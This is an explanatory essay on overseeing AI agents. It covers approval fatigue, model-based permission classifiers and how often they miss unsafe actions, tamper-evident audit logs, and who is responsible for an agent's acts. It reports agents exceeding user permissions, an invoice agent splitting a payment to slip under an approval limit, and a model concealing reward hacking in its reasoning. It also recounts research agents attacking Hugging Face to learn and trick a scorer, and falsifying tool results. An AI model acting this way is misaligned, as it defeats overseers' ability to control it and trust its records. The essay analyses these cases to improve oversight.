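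Plans are also a weak check because the agent doesn't have to follow them. The invoice agent decided to combine two orders only partway through the run, so an honest plan would have restated its instructions, and the manager would have approved it.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied how developers supervise software agents. Developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. They also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same research to show that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Those developers pay less attention to the steps once they have approved the plan.

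A convincing account of the process can make errors harder to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, lets users edit its plan, and lists its steps with screenshots. In the first study, participants working with the agent tried to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts gave the wrong answer. One participant ended up with the wrong food order because they believed the agent's log, which listed an item as added.

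The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the overall process and the most with a display built around the requirements of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. The team then built a new interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a clearer display will not by itself make approval reliable.

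Asking for confirmation at a few points during the task may be the better compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, though that isn't evidence that they catch more. In their own survey, 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a company could ask for approval only at those steps. European trading firms already limit review in this way, showing a person only the orders that automatic limits have blocked. Yan's third group suggests that fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention, although a day of 18 actions is too short to tire anyone.

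### When the approver is a model

If people add half a percentage point, a company may be tempted to let a model approve on its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's classifier does this. Claude Code can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. For other actions, such as shell commands, a first pass gives a quick yes or no and tends to block. A second pass then reasons at length about anything the first flagged. In the version Anthropic describes, both passes ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model.

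The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When its engineers left the explanations and tool results in, the classifier did worse. When they showed it only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. So an approver does better without the agent's explanations, but still needs to know what the user wanted.

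Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17 percent), though with so few cases the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. It also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a piece of work as permission to overwrite shared history.

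A manager who approves a payment agrees to it on the company's behalf, whereas the classifier only estimates whether the user would agree to an action or already has. The user may not even know about the action. The estimate may be very good, but the classifier still can't authorize something nobody had considered and take responsibility for it, as a manager can.

Separation of duties raises a further difficulty when proposer and approver are copies of one model. How much a second check helps depends on this product:

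```
chance that a bad act goes through =
    chance that the agent proposes it
  × chance that the approver allows it, given that the agent proposed it
```

The condition in the last line matters because an approver may catch most bad actions in general and still miss most of the ones this agent proposes, if both misread something in the same way. Suppose the invoice agent gets ten invoices in a thousand wrong. An approver that misses 17 percent of such errors lets about two through, while one that misses 70 percent lets seven through.

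*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as to cancel a stale job when several similar jobs belonged to different people. Each task had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things outside the list. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0 percent), including some that never reached its classifier. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it evaluated (70.3 percent) and blocked nearly a third of the safe ones.

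The agent and the classifier both ran on Sonnet 4.6, so the result fits the idea that a model repeats its own misreadings when it reviews them. It doesn't prove this, because Ji and colleagues did not try a different model as approver and made the tasks hard by deliberately putting permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For the latter reason, they caution against comparing their rate with Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since. In Yan's study, a model flagged every unrequested action, but a researcher's script had proposed those actions, so the approver had no shared misreading to repeat. The actions were also much easier to catch, since a lounge pass nobody asked for is easier to recognise than somebody else's job with a similar number. To tell whether the shared model or the difficulty of the tasks explains the different results, someone would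 have to show the same proposals to the agent's own model and to models from other developers.

The overlap between people and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment shows that even different kinds of reviewer aren't fully independent. But an approver with correlated errors may be better than an independent one who has stopped reading. Ji and colleagues did not test human reviewers on their vague tasks, so it is unknown whether tired people would have caught more than three in ten.

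The actions that skipped the classifier show a simpler fault. In 93 of the 253 cases the agent changed a file directly, often because the usual command was missing and the agent could edit the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows such edits on the assumption that people can review them later. The agent wasn't evading anyone. The invoice company would have the same problem if it required approval for every payment but let the agent edit the ledger without approval.

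Some companies combine automated and human approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who built his own version of auto mode before Anthropic's existed. A small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the rest to a person. He now uses auto mode for all his coding but checks by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each action when he works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their exceptions are stronger evidence than their praise.

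### What the law expects of an approver

Financial reporting has the most developed rules on separated duties. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of US public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must test them too. Separating duties over payments is a standard control. The auditing standard for these tests, AS 2201, has the auditor determine whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it effectively. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the standard, and its staff warned in a 2013 alert on these audits that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review works.

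Auditors distrusted bare signatures well before AI agents, and they would have reason to distrust a manager's 50th approval of the afternoon. They can look for better evidence, such as the questions she asked and the payments she sent back. A company could also occasionally plant a false invoice in her queue, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray screener's display. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each person one such test.

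A model in the manager's place would not automatically break these rules, because auditors already accept automated controls. AS 2201 lets them carry a test of a fully automated control forward to later years if the program hasn't changed. That suited the older invoice program well. It suits a classifier only while the company can keep the model fixed, and the auditor would be carrying forward an error rate measured on past cases. The company would also have to argue that two copies of a model are separate in the sense the control requires. Fraud is less of a worry with two models, which have nothing to gain from it, but the control is also meant to catch honest mistakes. How well it does that depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, which the company probably doesn't know.

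Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias). Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, which may be an advantage if people stop reviewing carefully after 50 prompts. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks set out what overseers must do, with little on whether anyone realistically can do it. An invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so the company could at most use Article 14 as a model.

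The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where a system identifies people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, except where EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If two independent reviewers each caught 13.6 percent of errors, like Anthropic's testers, together they would catch about 25 percent. At the testers' late-session rate of 5 percent, they would catch only about 10 percent. Reviewers should do far better when carefully comparing two faces than when glancing at a shell command. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match has a reason to look less hard.

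These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

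## Can an audit trail show why an agent acted?

If the manager approved a payment without reading it, or never saw it because it was under the limit, the company has only its records to explain what happened. An auditor who finds the two payments to the packaging supplier wants to know who made them, what exactly happened, who had allowed it, and why. How much of this an ordinary log can tell her depends on who or what was acting:

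| | Clerk | Older invoice program | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Her login, if nobody borrowed it | The service account and the code version | The agent's identity, if it has its own |
| What | Two payments, with amounts and times | The same | The same, but not the documents it read or the script it wrote |
| Under what authority | Her role | The approved release | A token naming the clerk and a permission to pay |
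| Why | Not in the log, but she can say | Not in the log, but the code is there to read | Not in the log, and there is no code or person to consult |

The missing reason mattered little with the older program, because the auditor could read the code that led to the payment and rerun the same invoice to confirm it.

Neither step works well on the agent. A language model is a very large set of numbers, none of which is a rule about invoices. The agent's script, if anyone kept it, would show how the agent arrived at $4,600 and $2,800, but not why it looked for a combination of orders instead of sending the invoice to a person.

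### Running it again

Giving the agent the same invoice a month later is a poor test of why it acted. Both orders are closed by then, so the same search returns different results, and the model's supplier may have replaced it. Even if the company restored the original data and model, the agent might answer differently.

A model can give different output for the same input even with its randomness setting at zero, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A hosted model processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the arithmetic. Occasionally the difference is enough to change which piece of text the model ranks highest. A model does repeat exactly when it runs alone on the company's own computer with a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices.

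The variation may be small at each step but add up over a whole run. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which over 98 percent of the output was the same when researchers regenerated it with fixed settings. In the paper's own tests, agents that wrote code produced the same output every time, while prose varied in wording. But each step of an agent's run depends on the one before. If each of 30 steps had a 98 percent chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat only about 55 percent of the time.

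Some of the variation comes from sources other than the model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code, unchanged, from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the 26 additional runs had differed only in what they printed. But in one case, the same call returned the same response and changed the database differently, which an auditor comparing only responses would have missed.

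Engineers can avoid the problem by recording every response from the model and the tools. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a replay reads these responses instead of calling the model again, so it reaches the same state every time. A strict mode also exposes any component that relied on unrecorded input, such as the clock. The auditor could step through the afternoon this way and confirm that the recorded responses lead to the two payments. She would not learn why the model responded as it did, because the replay doesn't run the model.

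An auditor can rerun any fixed rules that stand between the agent and its tools. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) built such a layer, which returns the same decision and reasons when given an old request with the evidence and version of the rules from that day. The auditor could then learn why the system allowed a payment of $4,600, but not why the agent proposed it.

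To find out why an agent split an invoice, an auditor could restore the agent's exact state just before the split, change one thing, and run that step again. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this approach to trace failures. Suppose the auditor suspects a note in the agent's memory saying that the supplier prefers separate payments. She runs the step 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent splits the invoice 18 times with the note and twice without, the note is probably the cause. She couldn't rerun a human clerk's decision this way. But the method requires a saved copy of the model's full input and continued access to the same version of the model, and many companies will have neither.

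### What the record has to hold

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, what material the agent had drawn on, which code was running, and who had delegated the task. For the first payment, the entry might look like this:

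```
entry 212    run 5521, finance/invoice-agent
proposed     post_payment  PO-7731  4600.00
rules        payment-limit version 12: under 5000.00, allow
approval     none required
executed     post_payment  PO-7731  4600.00
effect       payment 88213 created, PO-7731 closed
material     invoice 7c1e..., open orders 09ab..., memory note 14
code         agent 3.2, tool descriptions e41d..., script 5f70...
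delegation   started by clerk07 at 13:58
```

The company should add the clerk's instruction and the version of the supplier's model to the audit trail. It also has to keep the documents themselves, because the short codes are hashes, or fingerprints, which only let an auditor confirm that a copy is genuine. If nobody kept the invoice, she can't read the request in it for two payments.

The details of each call matter more than its name. An internet draft on agent identity sets out seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026) points out that these include the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The company could meet that minimum while logging both payments as `post_payment` without the amounts.

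Versions matter because the meaning of an entry can change. If the company redefines what counts as a supplier payment in November, an October entry with that label becomes ambiguous. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore give every definition a permanent version number and have each record point to the version in force at the time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) similarly uses signed receipts that tie an action to the exact delegation and policies behind it.

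*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) designs an approval record for cases where an agent has halted and a person must decide whether it may continue. The person signs the system's evidence together with her decision, its scope and her rationale, so nobody can later swap in different evidence. The signature proves that someone with her key made the decision, but it can't prove that the key wasn't stolen or that she understood the evidence. Still, the rationale field is one of the few places in these designs where a person writes down a reason.

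With a full record, the auditor could rule out some reasons for the split payment. If the $5,000 limit appears nowhere in the agent's instructions, its memory or the documents it retrieved, the agent is very unlikely to have split the invoice to stay under it. It might still have guessed that such a limit existed, since many companies have one. The auditor could also see whether the clerk had asked for separate payments or the invoice had specified them. If the record held both a note and an invoice that could explain the split, she would need the rerun to choose between them.

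The logged material includes bank details and other people's correspondence, so companies have reason not to keep it forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026) handles this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping their hashes and the decisions. An auditor can still check that the sequence of entries is intact, but can no longer investigate why the agent acted.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

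Anyone who can edit the log can also edit the evidence in it. Cryptographers worked out the standard defence decades ago. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it from Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps to Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. At the invoice company it would work like this:

1. The recorder writes each entry in a fixed format, so the same content always produces the same bytes.
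2. It joins the previous entry's hash to the new entry and computes a hash of the two together. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues write this as *hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)*, where *Rᵢ* is the new entry, *hᵢ₋₁* the previous hash, and SHA-256 the function that computes the fingerprint.
3. It signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
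4. At intervals it sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the company's control.

To verify the log, the auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning. If someone has changed the amount in entry 212 from $4,600 to $460, the recomputed hash will not match the one stored with that entry or the copy included in entry 213. To hide the change, they would have to recompute and re-sign every hash from entry 212 onward. This protection adds little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and publishing regular fingerprints of 100,000 actions on a public blockchain cost them $2.30.

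The fourth step is easy to leave out, but the others are much weaker without it. If someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that a verifier can't tell a shortened log from one that was always that short unless somebody has kept the count and the last hash elsewhere. An operator who controls both the database and the signing key can rewrite the whole history, as Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge about their own product. Only someone with an earlier copy could show that the history had changed.

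Someone also has to run the check. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

A hash chain can show whether a log was altered after it was written, but not whether it was accurate in the first place. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, the program around the model that carries out its actions and usually writes the log. They then made the harness falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 passed verification because nobody had altered the records after the harness wrote them.

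### A second writer

Omissions also happen without sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records looked complete but lacked calls the model had made. The researchers found the gaps only because they had kept their own log of the harness's exchanges with the model and its actions on its environment.

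Comparing that ledger with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations in one test, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading did much worse in a separate test of 115 altered records. The best of three AI models flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

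Accountants solved a similar problem long ago by checking a company's books against its bank statement. The invoice company therefore has an independent record of payments. If the agent made a third payment and left it out of its log, the payment would still appear on the bank statement. The company probably has no independent log of the scripts the agent runs or the records it edits. It could create one by making the agent send every consequential action through a gateway that another team runs and that keeps its own log.

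Zhao shows what an auditor can conclude from such records with the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, typed into its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval covering it. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim as the firm's policy defines approval. If the server's log for that hour has been lost, the auditor can't call the email a violation and should report the question as undecidable. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the mail gateway's log to an approval. Auditors have long known that such claims are harder to support than to disprove, but agents make the problem worse because an agent often writes the only record that it asked permission.

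### The agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor who wants to know why an agent acted will naturally look there. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave this text out of their record because, they argue, it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Suppliers also often return only a summary of the reasoning.

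Reasoning written during the run is still better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. If the auditor asks the agent in November why it split an invoice in October, the model composes an answer from whatever records it can see, as any other reader of those records would. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one. Text written before an action is at least an input to what follows, since the model reads its own earlier words as it continues.

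That text can still omit what influenced the agent. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they knew the hint had influenced it and checked whether its reasoning mentioned that influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward through a loophole. It learned to use the loophole in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of six settings its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

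The models could answer these questions without writing much down. When a task is too complicated for that, they have to write out more of their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models then struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor reading that reasoning. A run of dozens of steps, like the invoice agent's, is probably closer to this case. But the evidence may get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A company that upgrades its model could therefore lose part of its audit evidence without changing its own logging.

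An auditor can therefore learn more from what the text includes than from what it omits. If the agent had written that two payments would stay under the manager's limit, she would have good evidence that the limit played a part. If it had written only that there were two orders and so two payments, she couldn't rule out that the limit played a part, though she could check that the script had found two orders. Readers tend to skip that check. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine agents' records and label which of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points.

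### A motive found in the records

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest attempt so far to work out from records why agents acted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal OpenAI research model. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

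According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents, which were taking a test, mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the team member from Redwood, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason in the transcripts was to learn enough about the scorer to trick it. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task. No person had intended any of this, and a log of logins and actions could not have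 revealed the agents' reasons.

The finding is more credible because the messages and the transcripts came from different systems and could be checked against each other, much as a company reconciles its books with its bank statements. The team picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

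However, more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. These falsifications were all small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless the two refer to different logs. The investigators also couldn't rerun anything with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

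Reading was the larger problem. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). If each had held only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours for one and about 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

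The team therefore gave most of the reading to other agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. METR reports that they made errors the researchers missed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's action was plainly malicious. The researchers could check only selected passages, and they couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had misled them.

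Most companies will never face an incident on this scale, but reading time matters in ordinary audits too. If the invoice agent takes 30 recorded steps for each of 200 invoices, it produces 6,000 entries a day. At 30 seconds each, reading one day's log would take 50 hours. The auditor has to sample, as she always has, or use fixed rules to select entries, such as flagging two payments to one supplier within an hour. A rule like that would have flagged the split invoice, but it would not have helped her decide which of the agent's other 199 invoices that day to check more closely.

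### What the law asks companies to keep

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, with duties that start to apply in December 2027. Under Article 12, a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system is working. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

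Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider that built a system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different rule. A company using an agent built on someone else's model may control only the record of tool calls, while the supplier holds the rest. Six months is also short for a financial audit. If a company kept logs for only six months, those for a January payment would be gone about seven months before an auditor examined it the following February. Accounting rules usually require companies to keep invoices and payment records much longer, but don't necessarily cover records of what a model read before it made a payment.

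Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim. He proposes that an organisation fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. Auditors already work roughly this way, and they test separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

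Audit regulators have so far addressed the subject indirectly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's amended standard on audit evidence applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, such as a supplier's invoice, the auditor must understand how the company received and processed it, and then either check whether the company altered it or test the controls over it. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in June 2025, but it concerns the tools auditors themselves use. Under the American standard, the auditor would compare the $7,400 invoice with the two payments the agent entered, and could see that they differ without knowing the agent's reasons.

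The invoice company could use Zhao's method to claim that whenever same-day payments to one supplier totalled more than $5,000 in October, a manager approved them. The bank's records and the approval log would settle that. The company might prefer to claim that its agent never splits an invoice to avoid the manager, but no record could settle that. Rerunning the agent with a different limit would only provide evidence for or against it.

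## Who is responsible when an agent does something nobody intended?

Suppose the invoice company kept every record, and the auditor has read all of run 5521. Neither the clerk nor the supplier asked for two payments. Nobody at the company meant to keep the $7,400 from the manager or foresaw that the agent might do so. The payments still bypassed the approval rule, and the auditor must record who is responsible.

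One possible entry is "nobody". Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for machines that learn, this would increasingly be the just answer. His argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had suitable control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. If a candle used properly burns down a house, the owner answers for it. If the candle explodes, its maker does.
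3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so no manual can specify what it will do.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control its particular acts.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those acts, and no one else is left.

Matthias imagines an office elevator that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so it would have to find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

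He also described how makers gradually lose control. A programmer can check every line they write, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it. With programs that write programs, "an additional layer of machine-generated code" comes between the maker and the result, and if the program runs out of the maker's sight, the maker may not learn of a fault until much later. This 2004 description fits the invoice agent and its script well. Step 4 still holds, but step 3 fits less well, since a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. The invoice agent is unpredictable mainly because nobody can read a rule about invoices in those weights, and because the documents it reads keep changing.

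### The decision to run it

Most critics accept that nobody could have predicted the particular act but deny that this excuses anyone. A drunk driver has little control over the car when it hits someone, but he had control when he picked up the keys, and we blame him for that. Philosophers call this tracing. Applied to agents, it places responsibility on whoever decided to start one. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, likewise says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task or a credential.

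Matthias anticipated this objection. He argued that an operator may know that 97 percent of elevators work close to their best, but that this is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine" and so doesn't help assign responsibility. This seems to be the weakest point in his argument. Statistical knowledge doesn't help decide who chose a particular split payment, but it is the right kind of knowledge for deciding who accepted the risk of split payments. A company that tested its agent on 3,000 old invoices knows that the agent might still split one every week. If it deploys the agent anyway, it has accepted roughly that many, as a vaccine maker accepts a known rate of side effects without knowing which patients will have them.

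Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, has a stronger version of this reply. In most American states, a company that blasts rock pays for the damage even if it took every possible care, because care cannot remove all the danger. Courts call such activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, applies the category to advanced AI to answer who should pay when models go wrong. On this reasoning, step 4 supports the opposite of step 5, because whoever chooses to run an agent that nobody can fully control pays for the harm it does. An agent that enters invoices is much less dangerous than dynamite, and I doubt a court would treat the two alike. The argument is better suited to agents that can break into other people's systems.

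A careful blaster has to pay for damage despite having done nothing wrong, which narrows the disagreement between Matthias and his critics. Matthias says he will mostly treat moral responsibility and legal liability together, and this makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The law can settle compensation by picking someone to pay. There may still be nobody to blame, and if everyone took care, perhaps nobody should be blamed. Matthias himself says that when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

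### Can the company answer instead?

Another reply is that an organisation can be responsible when none of its members is. The law has long treated employers this way. *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (Wein, 1992) traces the idea to slavery. In early Roman law, the owner of a slave who caused damage had to hand him over to the victim, and later could pay instead. Once workers were legally free and no longer their employer's property, courts developed the doctrine of *respondeat superior*. It makes an employer pay for harm an employee does in the course of the work, even if the employer had no part in it, mostly because the employer can afford to. Wein thought automation would bring back the older logic, since companies once again own what does their work.

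Under the doctrine, an employer is generally not liable when an employee was on personal business, such as driving the delivery van to visit a friend. This exception would rarely apply to agents. The invoice agent had no personal business, and it split the invoice as a way of paying it, which was its job.

A company can pay, apologise, explain and change its procedures, which is most of what a supplier or an auditor needs. It is harder to assign responsibility within the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced cases with nobody to blame long before machine learning. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where each person contributed a little and has a fair excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci repeat a description of such organisations as having "no soul to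 blame and no body to kick", and they worry that the more often people have a legitimate excuse, the less reason they have to be careful.

They also think Matthias ran several problems together, and they separate four. The right-hand column applies them to the split invoice:

| Gap | What is missing | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody meant to avoid the limit |
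| Moral accountability | People who can explain to each other what they did and why | The clerk can't tell the auditor why one invoice became two payments |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | None, unless the company were a public agency |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their duty to prevent harm, and can act on it | Nobody had the job of checking the agent's payments against the approval rule |

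Matthias's argument concerns culpability, but the auditor would do better to start with active responsibility, because the company could have closed the gap in its controls beforehand without predicting what the agent would do. It only had to notice that a limit on single payments doesn't cap the total of two. Making someone responsible for checking this would also change the answer on culpability, since a person who had that job and didn't do it would have no excuse.

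### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, an organisation looking for someone to blame usually picks a person who worked closely with it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had only limited control over the system. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish's main cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where much of the public blame fell on operators and pilots who had been sharing control with automation.

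In March 2018, an Uber test car running self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted her, but they also found that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk and that Uber had supervised its operators inadequately. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she was still in a moral crumple zone because her share of the punishment was much larger than her share of the control.

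Wein gives an older example, in which the nearest human was the customer. Mr. Stagg put $608 into a Colorado cash machine in January and didn't notice that the receipt was dated March. When his account was short in April, he told the bank about the mistake. A week later the bank accused him of theft, and he spent two days in jail.

At the invoice company, the manager would be the crumple zone. Suppose the company makes her approve every payment the agent proposes, and she approves both halves of the split invoice because each matches a real order. If the invoice turns out to be fraudulent, the log will show her name, and under company policy whoever approves a payment is responsible for it. She could have refused, but nothing she was shown gave her a reason to. The company decided how many requests she got and what each one showed, and it knew, or could have read, how quickly people stop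 checking.

To tell whether the manager was careless or is a crumple zone, taking the blame for a flawed process, the company could show the same pair of payments to several careful colleagues. If most of them approve the pair, the fault is in the process, and disciplining the manager won't prevent the same mistake.

The clerk may be even worse off if the agent runs on her login. According to IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, reusing a login this way shifts liability onto someone who never approved the action. IBM is selling identity software there, but the point holds whether or not anyone buys it.

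### Attributing the act without finding the intent

Contract law already has a workable rule. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, because, in the words of the official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". The drafters recognized that this reasoning might not last. In another comment, they assumed that electronic agents act only within preset programming, but added that if AI produces programs that can write their own instructions, courts may read the definition to include them.

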